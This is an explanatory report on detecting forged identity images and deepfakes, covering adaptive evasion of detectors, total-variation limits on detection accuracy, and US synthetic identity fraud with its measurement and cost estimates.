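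The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Resubmitting the same image gains nothing if the detector always gives it the same score. But one video can amount to many attempts. *Ghost Attack* (2026) counts a video as a breach if the system accepts even one frame. It tested faces that can evade face matching, morph detection and liveness detection together, and reports success rates of up to 32.75%. Its tests include a face matcher set to accept 5% of strangers, 500 times NIST's limit, so stricter systems may do better.

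### Selection of methods that survive

A detector can let through few forgeries on average and still miss every forgery made by one method, as in ISO/IEC's example of two systems. A forger who finds that method can keep using it.

The same thing can happen across a whole population of forgers, even if none of them understands the detector. Suppose forgers use ten methods equally often. Nine of them pass 5% of the time and the tenth passes 50% of the time, so 9.5% of forgeries pass overall. If forgers then use each method in proportion to its successes in the previous round, the pass rate rises to 29% in the next round and 46% in the round after that, even though the methods and the detector stay the same. Real forgers would probably switch more slowly, since they don't all share results and some methods cost more.

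Detector companies can use selection too. Miyachi and Uys explain that the competition that supplies BitMind's training data pays participants partly according to how often their images and videos fool the current detectors. This gives BitMind successful fakes to train on, though only from methods that participants are willing to submit.

### Training a generator against a detector

Forgers with access to the detector's scores, or to a copy of the detector, can automate the search by training a generator to produce images that the detector accepts. The generative adversarial network (GAN) is an exact model of this process. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the GAN, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the detector to the police.

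The generator *G* turns random noise *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The detector, which they call the discriminator, outputs *D*(*x*), the probability that image *x* is genuine. Training pursues the objective

min over *G*, max over *D* of: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

E is the average over genuine images in the first term and over generated images in the second. The detector raises the total by scoring genuine images near 1 and generated images near 0. The generator lowers it by making images that the detector scores as genuine.

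For any fixed generator, the best possible detector outputs

*D*(*x*) = *p*_genuine(*x*) ÷ (*p*_genuine(*x*) + *p*_generated(*x*)),

where the two *p*'s say how common such an image is among genuine and generated images. An image three times as common among genuine ones scores 0.75. At equilibrium, the generator reproduces the genuine distribution exactly and the best detector outputs ½ for every image. Its AUROC is then 0.5, and a bank that wanted to catch 95% of forgeries would have to reject 95% of honest applicants.

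The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a detector that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training often falls short. A generator may end up producing only a few kinds of image, and it may leave traces that the detector it trained against never learned to find. The 21 generators in BitMind's test included two GANs, and the company's detector caught images from both almost perfectly. This does not settle whether forgeries could become impossible to detect in principle.

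More recent work has trained existing generators against detectors. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make an image generator's pictures more realistic by rewarding it when two detectors rated its output as real. A third detector, kept out of training, also became easier to fool. The average probability it gave to an image being real rose from 15% for the original generator to 32%, though it still rated the average image as probably fake. Some of the increase may come from greater realism in general, since a rival generator tuned on human preferences reached 25%.

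Defenders can use the same approach. In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) alternately trained an image editor to fool a detector and the detector to catch the edits. Over three rounds, the detector's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.1% to 76.0% to 79.5%. The benchmark's fakes did not come from the editor, so the detector was learning more than how to spot that editor's work. But the fakes were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show that the detector can beat a forger who keeps adapting. After the last round, the detector still mistook 30% of genuine photographs for fakes, which is far too many for a bank to use it for identity checks.

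Bao and colleagues also withheld the reward unless the editor had made the requested edit, because it could otherwise have passed the detector by leaving photographs almost untouched. Forgers face a similar constraint, because a licence that passes is useless to them if it no longer shows the name they need.

### Who moves first?

Game theory describes how such constraints limit adaptation. In the model by Dalvi and colleagues, disguising a message carries a penalty for the spammer, and getting it through brings a gain. The spammer picks the disguise that works with the smallest penalty, and uses it only if the penalty is smaller than the gain. A filter designed to account for this response checks which spam messages a spammer could have disguised to look like the one it has received, at a penalty smaller than the gain.

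In the main test, the ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before spammers responded and all 481 afterwards. The filter that allowed for the response missed 93. It did less well when spammers swapped words for synonyms instead of adding words, missing 164 messages while the ordinary filter missed 408. The test also assumed that each side knew what the other stood to gain or lose, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

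The repeated game never reached a stable outcome. Words that made a message look innocent stopped helping once spammers had used them heavily. Spammers dropped them, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and the words became useful again. A bank that retrains its detector only on recent forgeries could face the same cycle.

Hardt and colleagues model classification as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then decides whether it is worth changing his features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The Jury should choose the classifier that will be most accurate after the Contestant responds, even if another is more accurate beforehand.

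Suppose a check scores documents from 0 to 100 for print quality. Forgeries score at most 50 and genuine documents at least 70, so a threshold of 60 makes no errors. Now suppose forgers learn the threshold, each extra point costs them €10, and an account is worth €300 to them. They will pay for up to 30 extra points, so every forgery that starts above 30 can now pass. A threshold of 81 would stop them, because even the best forgery would need 31 extra points. But it would also reject genuine documents that score between 70 and 80, unless their owners improved them, for instance by taking a better photograph.

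In Hardt and colleagues' model, honest people can make such changes too, whereas in Dalvi and colleagues' only the adversary can. Honest customers who have to retake photographs bear part of the burden of keeping forgers out.

Both models suggest that detectors should rely on features that are hard to fake, even if easily faked ones are better at identifying today's forgeries. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. Spammers can easily change the length of a post, but a post without its link may no longer serve their purpose. A classifier that accounted for these differences between features beat a standard one even when spammers made only small changes and the assumed differences were partly wrong.

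A bank can only guess forgers' costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a defender who doesn't know these costs and has to learn from how people respond. Hardt and colleagues prove that for some costs, even with full information, no efficient method can always come close to the best classifier unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

### How much accuracy does deliberate evasion cost?

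*Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports that deliberate evasion cut the strongest existing detector's accuracy from 83.9% to 1.75%, and that of several others to zero. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the evasion must have done more than hide traces of forgery. It pushed nearly every image to the wrong side of the detector's threshold.

In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on generated videos of invented politicians. They altered these videos by amounts that are hard to see, and also altered genuine videos to make them look fake. The table compares an ordinary detector, one that Mavali and colleagues built to resist evasion, and Tau-Anchor, which Cakiroglu and colleagues built. At the thresholds used, each detector wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered genuine videos.

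| Detector | Fakes caught, unaltered | Fakes caught, smallest change | Fakes caught, change four times as large | Genuine videos flagged, change four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector (CLIP probe) | 36% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mavali and colleagues' detector | 39% | 34% | 24% | 62% |
| Tau-Anchor | 78% | 73% | 59% | 22% |

The attacker in this test knew the whole detector, which few forgers do, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a bank. But they show that developers can make a detector much harder to evade. An altered fake stays flagged only if its original score exceeded the threshold by more than the alteration can lower it. Tau-Anchor uses a network whose scores shift less when the input changes slightly, and its training pushes the scores of borderline fakes further above the threshold.

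A forger who knows less about a detector can still make it miss more fakes. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's image detector on images altered to fool seven other detectors. When set to flag 1% of genuine images, BitMind's detector caught 71% of unaltered fakes, 44% after the smallest alteration and 11% after the largest.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means adding evasive examples to the training data. Serrano and colleagues found that it worked well on images like those used in training. After retraining on examples designed against several detectors, the strongest attack's success rate against a different detector fell from 89.8% to 14.4%. On images from another dataset, it fell only from 66.7% to 54.1%. Retraining on a weaker attack could raise that attack's success on the other dataset, from 48% to 66% when the attacker used the same type of detector. A bank whose customers'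 photographs differ from the training images may therefore get much less protection than a test suggests.

None of these experiments used a bank's own system. Several also measured how far an image can be altered, but not whether doing so would be profitable.

### What limits adaptation?

Adapting a forgery to a detector takes money and time. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested an attack that needs only a detector's scores, and allowed it 1,000 queries per video. If an identity check allowed three attempts per source, a forger would need 334 sources to make that many queries, and most identity checks don't reveal scores. Serrano and colleagues consider attacks that rely on many queries often infeasible in practice. However, attempt limits give little protection against a forgery designed on a stand-in detector, because the forger may need to submit it only once.

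Evasion can also leave evidence. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested a liveness check with random gestures in 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and some with real-time face swaps. The face swaps took longer to satisfy the check, so response time could be an extra signal. That signal may not last, because faster software would shorten the delay. Some honest users are also slow, so it could flag them by mistake.

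Banks can withhold feedback by keeping scores private and not saying which step an application failed, but an honest customer who isn't told that a photograph was blurred can't easily correct it. Banks can also delay decisions. If each decision takes a day, a forger who waits for one result before making the next change needs 50 days for 50 rounds. Delay does little against 50 different forgeries submitted at once.

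Many forgers also adapt poorly or not at all. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries often act suboptimally, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions whether people respond as rationally as the standard model assumes. One careless application, for example, exposed the ABN AMRO fraud. A detector that a determined expert could defeat may therefore still stop most of the forgeries a bank receives.

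A small adaptive minority can account for most of the forgeries that get through. Suppose 1,000 forgers each submit one forgery. If 50 of them adapt and pass 60% of the time, while the other 950 pass 2% of the time, the adaptive 5% would produce about 30 of the 49 successful forgeries. Forgers who never adapt can also buy from someone who does. If a supplier as large as OnlyFake learned to pass a detector, it could quickly put thousands of forgeries that pass into circulation.

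## Can forgeries become impossible to detect?

At the GAN's theoretical equilibrium, generated images match genuine ones exactly, and no detector can do better than guess. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that the highest possible accuracy then equals the share of whichever class is more common. If one applicant in 100 is a forger, a bank would be most accurate if it approved everyone, but it would be right 99% of the time without catching a single forger. Real generators don't match genuine images exactly, and how much detection remains possible depends on the size of the gap, which statisticians measure with total variation distance.

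### Total variation distance

Take any yes-or-no test of an image, and compare how often the answer is yes for forged and for genuine images. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference that any test can produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of image are distributed identically and 1 if no image could be of both kinds. Exactly,

TV = ½ × the sum over all images *x* of |*p*_genuine(*x*) − *p*_forged(*x*)|,

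where the two *p*'s say how common image *x* is among genuine and among forged images.

Suppose the only thing a bank can observe is whether a card's print looks sharp, medium or soft:

| Print | Genuine cards | Forged cards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Soft | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. Checking whether the print is soft achieves this difference, and no other test can exceed it.

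### A ceiling on recall

A detector is also a yes-or-no test, since it flags some images and passes the rest. The difference between its recall and its false alarm rate (BPCER) cannot exceed TV, so

recall ≤ false alarm rate + TV.

If TV is 0.1 and the bank tolerates 1% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 11% of forgeries, however much data or computing power its developers have. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the same bound from Le Cam's lemma, a classical result showing that the false alarm rate and the share of missed forgeries always add up to at least 1 − TV. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses the bound as an average error. With equal numbers of genuine and forged items, the best possible detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time, which is 45% at a TV of 0.1, compared with 50% for random guessing.

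The ceiling can be far above what any detector can achieve. In the printed-card example, a bank that accepts 1% false alarms can do no better than flag one soft card in 20, which catches 1.5% of forgeries. Reaching the 11% ceiling would require the whole 10-point excess of forgeries to fall among images that make up only 1% of genuine ones.

The bound also gives a minimum TV from a detector's measured error rates. In the DHS test, Microblink's system caught 99.1% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine IDs, so TV was at least about 0.96 for those images. A detector can meet NIST's looser limits of 10% for both errors only if TV is at least 0.8. A detector's failure doesn't establish a maximum TV. The finely blended text edits that defeated every entry in the DeepID challenge may have been nearly identical to genuine text, or they may have contained traces that no team's detector measured.

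### A ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate. The curve can't rise above the line recall = false alarm rate + TV, or above 1. The line reaches 1 when the false alarm rate is 1 − TV, and the area beneath it up to that point is (1 − TV²)/2. The remaining strip is 1 high and TV wide, so its area is TV. Adding the two areas gives the formula for the maximum AUROC, 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

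| TV | Highest possible recall at 1% false alarms | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.89 | 90% | 0.994 |

Sadasivan and colleagues use the last case to show how little genuine and forged items can overlap if detection is to be reliable. A detector can catch 90% of forgeries while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine items only if the overlap is at most 11%.

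The best detector always reaches the ceiling on recall at one threshold, but it does not always reach the AUROC ceiling, because AUROC depends on all thresholds. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling for every pair of distributions. For the printed cards, the best possible AUROC is 0.565, below the ceiling of 0.595.

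Sadasivan and colleagues stated their result for generated text, but, as they note, it holds for any two probability distributions. The proof requires only that genuine and forged items come from two such distributions and that the detector bases its decision on the item alone. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the result to generated images. Before this proof, Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, had treated deepfake detection as a statistical test and derived limits on its error for images from GANs.

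Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as generators improve, which the theorem doesn't establish. Their evidence is that larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced text closer to ordinary web text. To make TV possible to estimate, they sorted the model's whole vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This discards most differences in wording and can only lower TV, so the experiment supports the direction of the trend but can't show how close the models' text had come to web text. It also provides no evidence about images.

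### Many forgeries from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a small TV prevents a detector from judging one item, but not from judging a large collection. Their example is a social media account with many posts, all written either by a person or by a machine. Similarly, one soft card is weak evidence of forgery, but 1,000 printed cards from one source would include about 200 soft ones if the source was genuine and about 300 if it was a forger. Random variation would change either count by only about 15 cards.

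In general, for *n* independent items from the same source,

TV of the whole collection ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(*n*/2).

The proof uses another measure of overlap, the Bhattacharyya coefficient *B*, which is the sum over all images of √(*p*_genuine(*x*) × *p*_forged(*x*)). It has three useful properties:

- *B* is at most √(1 − TV²).
- For *n* independent items, the coefficient of the whole collection is *B* multiplied by itself *n* times.
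- TV is always at least 1 − *B*.

Applying the third property to the whole collection gives the formula. These steps are standard. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026), by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses similar ones, though its bound is somewhat weaker.

If TV is 0.1 for one item, it is at least 0.39 for 100 items and 0.99 for 1,000. With 1,000 items, then, some detector exists whose two error rates add up to less than 1%. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of TV, so at a TV of 0.01 the formula guarantees the same values only for 10,000 and 100,000 items.

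Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, notes that the total variation distance (TV) of a collection is at most the sum of the TVs of its items. If each of a forger's images has a TV of 0.001, a collection of 100 has a TV of at most 0.1, so a bank that linked them could catch at most 11% of such collections with 1% false alarms.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that giving a simple text detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. This improvement is surprisingly large, because adding two independent scores would raise AUROC only to about 81% if the scores followed bell curves. Something else in the experiment may have helped, such as the same passage appearing in several pairs. Their broader finding, that detection improves with longer text, held for several detectors. It also held after another model paraphrased the text, though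 accuracy was about 15% lower.

Identity checks rarely involve such large collections. An applicant submits one licence and one selfie. A video contains hundreds of frames, but they show the same face in the same light, so they provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent images. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that detection requires more of them.

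A bank could instead collect a forger's images across applications, if it can link them. If the images behind the 47 ABN AMRO accounts each had a TV of 0.1, the formula would guarantee a TV of only 0.21 for all of them together. The link would be much stronger evidence than the images, since honest people don't open 47 accounts in different names.

Pooling unlinked applications hardly helps. If 1% of a bank's applicants are forgers and their images have a TV of 0.1 from genuine ones, the TV between the bank's mix of images and an all-genuine mix is only 0.001 per image. The formula then guarantees a TV of 0.99 only after ten million applications. Even then, the bank would learn only that some applications were forged, not which ones.

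### How close are image generators to this limit?

People often can't tell generated faces from real ones, but we can learn little about TV from this because TV depends on the best possible test. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to alter images so that software couldn't tell real from generated either. They shrank, cropped and blurred both kinds of images, and trained new classifiers on each version. The table shows their best results for faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. Half of the images were real, so TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1.

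| Image size in pixels | Accuracy | Implied minimum TV |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.2% | 0.72 |
| 4 × 4 | 58.4% | 0.17 |
| 1 × 1 | 52.6% | 0.05 |

The classifier was right 86% of the time even at 16 × 16 pixels, where faces are so blurred that a person would see no difference between real and generated ones. The differences also went beyond fine texture. When Rafi and colleagues kept only the positions of 68 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, classifiers were still 75–78% accurate for three types of generator.

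For these generators, TV was close to 1 at ordinary image sizes. All of them predate 2025, and newer ones may be closer to the limit. Rafi and colleagues also trained the classifiers on about 56,000 fake faces from the same generator they were tested on, an advantage that banks lack. TV describes what a detector could do if it knew both distributions perfectly. A bank facing a new generator has few or no examples of its output, so its detector can miss forgeries that are easy to separate in principle, as happened with DeepSpeak.

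A bank also has to deal with many distributions at once. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since students, novelists and lawyers write differently, and that good separation between one pair of sources is little evidence of good separation between others. In one study he discusses, seven text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers. In another, detectors built for a particular exam separated human and generated essays almost perfectly. Genuine selfies also vary with the phone and the lighting, so a forgery that differs clearly from well-lit photographs may be hard to distinguish from dim ones.

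Identity documents could be easier to imitate than faces. Aczel and colleagues trained generators of one type on 19 collections of small images. Detectors struggled most with very simple collections, which the generators reproduced almost perfectly, and smaller detectors also struggled with very varied ones. Licences of one design are simple in this sense, because the cards are mostly identical. But the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, far too small to show microtext or a security pattern. In a separate test on medical scans, detection became easier as resolution rose to 128 × 128.

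### TV depends on what the detector observes

Rafi and colleagues' results also show that TV depends on the channel through which a detector sees the forgery. Shrinking or compressing an image can only lower TV or leave it unchanged, because any test of the reduced image could also be run on the original by reducing it first. An identity check that shrinks every upload to save bandwidth may therefore lower the limit on how well it can detect forgeries. Asking for more evidence, such as a second photograph from another angle, can only raise that limit or leave it unchanged.

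The bank can also choose what to ask after seeing the first answers. Schnell contrasts a text detector, which has only a finished essay to work with, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can pursue a suspicious reply. He shows that the same error formula applies to the whole exchange, but the interrogator can choose the questions that make TV largest. A liveness check that asks for an unpredictable movement is a simple version of this. The check helps only if a forger's software responds differently from a real face.

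*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) considers forgers who can choose from a set of permitted edits before submitting an image. The best image-only check can guarantee a gap between its average scores for genuine and edited images equal to the smallest total variation distance (TV) the forger can reach. If one kind of edit leaves a TV of 0.6 and another leaves 0.1, the guaranteed gap is at most 0.1. This limit depends on which edits still serve the forger's purpose. Keeping the detector secret doesn't change the limit, but it can make the best edit harder to find.

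A cryptographic signature changes what the bank observes much more. It is a code attached to a file that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If every genuine image carries a valid signature and no forger can produce one, checking the signature perfectly separates genuine images from forgeries, and TV is 1 even if the pictures are identical. Better image generation does not change this gap, because the forger lacks the key.

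The gap is smaller if some customers can't supply a signature or some forgers can. If a share *s* of genuine images and a share *f* of forged ones carry valid signatures, this test guarantees a TV of at least *s* − *f*. With *s* at 60% and *f* at 1%, the minimum is 0.59, but a bank that required signatures would turn away 40% of its honest customers. If it accepted unsigned images, forgers would submit those, and the bank would again depend on any remaining difference in the pixels. Schnell adds that a valid signature doesn't prove that the history recorded with a file is true or complete. It also doesn't show that the person submitting a signed document is its owner.

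## Why do invented people pass identity checks?

A bank can receive an unaltered selfie from a real, present applicant and still open an account for someone who doesn't exist. The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) offers a voluntary industry definition of synthetic identity fraud as combining personal information to fabricate a person or organisation for dishonest gain. For example, a fraudster may combine a real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth.

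The definition depends on how the fraudster made the identity, not on whether he pays his bills. It includes people who use a false identity to get housing or a bank account and never intend to default. A lender that looks only for unpaid debts will miss them.

### Stolen and invented identities

In ordinary identity theft, a fraudster poses as a real person and uses that person's credit. In account takeover, the fraudster gains control of an account the victim already has. Either way, the victim will probably notice unfamiliar charges or debts. The ABN AMRO accounts were identity theft because the names on them belonged to real people.

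The name on a synthetic identity doesn't belong to a real person. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives the example of Sam, a 30-year-old copywriter whose name and date of birth are fictitious and whose Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old.

Sam can acquire a credit record because credit bureaus, the companies that record people's borrowing, open a file when a lender asks about someone unknown, even if the lender then refuses the application. Other lenders may take that file as evidence that Sam exists. If one of them eventually grants him a small loan and he repays it, his record improves just as an honest new borrower's would. Months or years later, he borrows as much as he can and disappears, which lenders call a "bust-out". According to the Federal Reserve, synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere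 because identification there relies heavily on fixed personal data.

A number that was never issued has no owner to complain. When there is a real owner, they seldom complain, because fraudsters favour the numbers of children, the elderly and homeless people, who rarely check their credit. Katie Wechsler told Congress on behalf of a group of financial companies that a child may learn of the fraud only when applying for a student loan at 18 (*Testimony of Katie Wechsler*, 2023). By then the credit bureau may treat the fraudster as the rightful holder, because it assumes that the first applicant to use a number is legitimate.

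### Why document and face detectors may not help

A fraudster using a synthetic identity can submit a genuine selfie, which passes the liveness check and matches any document that carries his own portrait. The claim that this face, name and number belong to one person is false, but nothing in the selfie shows that.

A document detector may be able to spot a forged licence, but the lender may never ask for a licence. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) notes that lenders can verify an applicant's details in several ways, including against data from other companies. If that data comes from a credit file created by the fraudster's own applications, the lender is checking his details against ones he supplied earlier.

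Meeting the applicant doesn't solve the problem either. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites a study by the fraud-analytics company ID Analytics in which only half of synthetic applicants used digital channels.

ID Analytics also estimated that fraud models built to catch ordinary identity theft failed to flag 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. The company had identified these applicants itself, so the estimate leaves out any that its methods missed. It also counts unflagged honest applicants as failures if the company had wrongly identified them as synthetic.

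### Late and missing labels

A detector learns from past applications that someone has labelled as fraudulent or genuine. For synthetic identities, these labels come late or not at all. The Federal Reserve cites an estimate by the credit bureau TransUnion that lenders write off, on average, fewer than 30% of accounts held by likely synthetic identities. The holders of the other accounts, more than 70%, were behaving like ordinary customers, and some may have been real people wrongly flagged as synthetic.

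Even when an invented customer defaults, the lender does not always label the case as fraud. It cannot find the customer and may decide that further investigation would cost more than it could recover. It then records an ordinary credit loss. The Federal Reserve notes that credit bureaus remove such a delinquency after seven years, so the fraudster can use the same identity again.

Fraudsters can also erase the evidence sooner by falsely claiming to be victims of identity theft, a practice called credit washing. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports that removals of written-off debts at consumers' request rose 595% between January 2024 and June 2026. Of the accounts opened after such a removal, lenders wrote off 12.5% at an early stage, compared with 3.7% of similar accounts. Real victims also request removals, so the increase does not measure false claims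 alone. When a claim is false, a detector trained on the resulting records learns to treat an invented borrower as a real victim of theft.

Missing labels also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 synthetic identities apply to a lender. The lender's detector catches 300, so its true recall is 30%. The other 700 open accounts, and the lender eventually recognises 70 of them as synthetic. The lender therefore counts 370 synthetic applicants, of which the detector caught 300, and calculates a recall of 81%.

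In general, if *R* is the true recall and *m* is the share of missed fraudsters whom the lender later identifies, then

measured recall = *R* ÷ (*R* + (1 − *R*) × *m*).

| Share of missed fraudsters later identified | Measured recall when true recall is 30% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 98% |

A lender's detector appears better when the lender investigates less. Delay in identifying fraud can even make a worsening detector seem to improve. Suppose true recall was 60% for applications three years ago and is 30% for this year's. If the lender has identified half of the fraudsters it missed three years ago but only a tenth of those it missed this year, measured recall rises from 75% to 81% even though true recall has halved. Comparing both groups at the same age, say 12 months after application, would remove the error caused by delay, but not the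 error caused by fraud that the lender never identifies.

Retraining can then make the detector worse. In the first example, the training data would include 370 synthetic identities labelled as fraud and 630 labelled as genuine. Most of the 370 are of a kind the detector already caught. It missed all 630 of the others, so the new detector would learn to keep missing identities like them. Treating recent accounts as unlabelled instead of genuine would reduce the damage, and random audits of accepted customers would supply some of the missing labels.

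### Checks against government records

The most direct test is to ask the authority that issued the number whether it matches the name and date of birth. Since 2020, the US Social Security Administration has offered lenders an electronic service for this, called eCBSV. With the applicant's consent, a lender submits all three details and receives a single "Yes" or "No", plus a warning if the number's holder has died.

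Wechsler gives rough figures for how well this works, based on an analysis by SentiLink, which sells fraud detection. About eight in 100 checks return "No". Of those eight, three are attempted fraud and five are generally legitimate customers who made a typing error or used a nickname. A lender that refused everyone with a "No" would therefore be wrong about five times in eight and would turn away about 5% of its honest applicants. The figures do not show what share of synthetic identities the service catches, because nobody counted the fraudsters who received a "Yes".

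A "Yes" doesn't rule out ordinary identity theft, and the Social Security Administration says the service does not prove identity.

Ten of the 16 companies that GAO interviewed said that receiving only a "No" limited the service's usefulness. They wanted to know which detail had failed to match. Officials replied that more detailed answers could show fraudsters how to exploit the service's tolerance for typing errors. A bank faces the same trade-off when it decides how much to tell a rejected applicant.

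Price has also limited use of the service. The annual fee for seven million checks rose from $276,500 in 2019 to $4.5 million in 2023, and several companies told GAO that they had cut back, mostly by checking only riskier customers or products. The service handled 76.8 million checks in the 2023 financial year, although the Social Security Administration had once projected 1.1 billion a year. The agency had no performance measures for the service's use or benefit, so the service's effect on synthetic identity fraud is unknown. In *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025), the agency responded to the audit by promising lower costs and improvements.

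### Shared details and behaviour over time

An invented person needs an address, a phone number and a device, and fraudsters who run many identities tend to reuse them. Lenders therefore look for several applicants with the same Social Security number, address, phone or internet connection. They also look for groups of people on one credit card who share neither a surname nor a city. Each applicant may look ordinary alone, so a lender or credit bureau has to compare accounts to find these links.

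Another clue is a history that doesn't fit the person's age. A real 40-year-old has usually left records before applying for credit, while a synthetic identity is more likely to appear first in a credit bureau's files. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) describes research that uses public records to find such identities before they cause losses.

Each of these clues also flags some honest people. The Federal Reserve warns that relying on the length of a credit history alone could shut out immigrants and people who have recently left prison. Honest families also share addresses and devices. The Federal Reserve recommends combining several clues, but it gives no recall or false alarm rate for any combination.

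Fraudsters can hide some links. SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) describes attackers who routed their traffic through home internet connections that major commercial detection lists did not include. These were identity theft attacks, but the same method would make synthetic applicants harder to link.

Once an account is open, the lender can watch for a sudden rise in borrowing across several accounts, falling repayments, or a burst of new applications. These signs often appear only after the bust-out has begun, so some companies try to predict the bust-out instead. Equifax's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Trends in the Automotive Industry* (2026) tested the company's own synthetic identity score on car loans to borrowers with the best credit ratings. Of the borrowers rated low-risk, 0.3% were at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 7.9% of those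 rated high-risk.

That is a 26-fold difference among borrowers whom an ordinary credit score would treat as equally safe, so Equifax's score does add information. But Equifax measured late payment, not fraud. The late payers may include real people in financial trouble, and the 92% who were not seriously behind may include synthetic identities that have not yet defaulted. Without confirmed labels, neither Equifax nor its customers can calculate the score's recall.

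### How much does synthetic identity fraud cost?

Published estimates for the United States range from under $200 million to $40 billion, partly because they measure different things.

| Amount | Period | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $182 million | 2021 | Reports to FinCEN | Suspicious activity that institutions linked to synthetic identities |
| $6 billion | 2016 | Auriemma, a consultancy | Losses of US lenders |
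| $20 billion | 2020 | A study cited by the Boston Fed | Losses |
| Over $35 billion | 2023 | An estimate repeated by the Boston Fed | Losses |
| $1.8 billion | 2020 | Datos Insights and Mitek | Losses on unsecured credit |
| $2.94 billion | 2025 | Datos Insights and Mitek | Losses on unsecured credit |
| $3.3 billion | End of 2024 | TransUnion | Credit available to suspected synthetic identities |
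| $2.4 billion | End of June 2026 | TransUnion | Credit available to suspected synthetic identities |

FinCEN's figure has the clearest origin because it comes from about 3,000 actual reports. GAO says it is probably too low, because institutions can't report fraud they have recorded as bad debt. Auriemma's $6 billion estimate implies about 400,000 cases in 2016, based on its own average of $15,000 per case. The Federal Reserve says such figures only illustrate the potential scale of the problem.

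The highest loss estimates have the weakest support. Boston Fed's *The Top Reads of 2025* (2025) says losses passed $35 billion in 2023, and Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* gives an industry range of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Neither explains the calculation behind its figures. A central bank's name lends these figures authority, but GAO's account of the earlier $20 billion figure shows that the Boston Fed was citing someone else's study.

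That study's figure for 2020 is 11 times the estimate from Datos Insights, a research firm, and Mitek, which sells identity checks. Their estimate covers only credit without collateral, such as cards and personal loans. According to RegTech Analyst's *Why synthetic fraud is now a systemic risk for banks*, their report draws on interviews and a survey of 114 fraud executives, who can't know about losses their companies never recognised. CFO Dive reports a projection of more than $3.1 billion for 2026.

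TransUnion adds up the credit available to suspected synthetic identities through car loans, bank cards, retail cards and unsecured personal loans. This total measures exposure at one moment, not money lost, and the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure*, also uses the word "exposure". The total is still a useful check on the other figures. If fraudsters could reach only about $3.3 billion at a time, they would have to use it all up and replace it more than ten times a year to cause $35 billion in annual losses, yet they often spend months or years building up a single identity. Either most of the loss falls outside these four kinds of credit, TransUnion misses most synthetic identities, or $35 billion is too high.

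No estimate of synthetic identity fraud is reliable as a national total. For US consumer lending, a few billion dollars a year is more plausible than tens of billions. TransUnion's series is the best guide to the trend, provided its method has stayed the same. The series fell 27% in 18 months, which could mean less fraud or more synthetic identities that TransUnion fails to recognise.

### What has generative AI changed?

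Synthetic identity fraud is much older than generative AI. The Federal Reserve says that it existed before computers were widely used, usually committed face to face, and that US prosecutors charged 18 people in 2013 in a very large credit card case. The 85–95% failure rate for ordinary fraud models also dates from 2019 or earlier.

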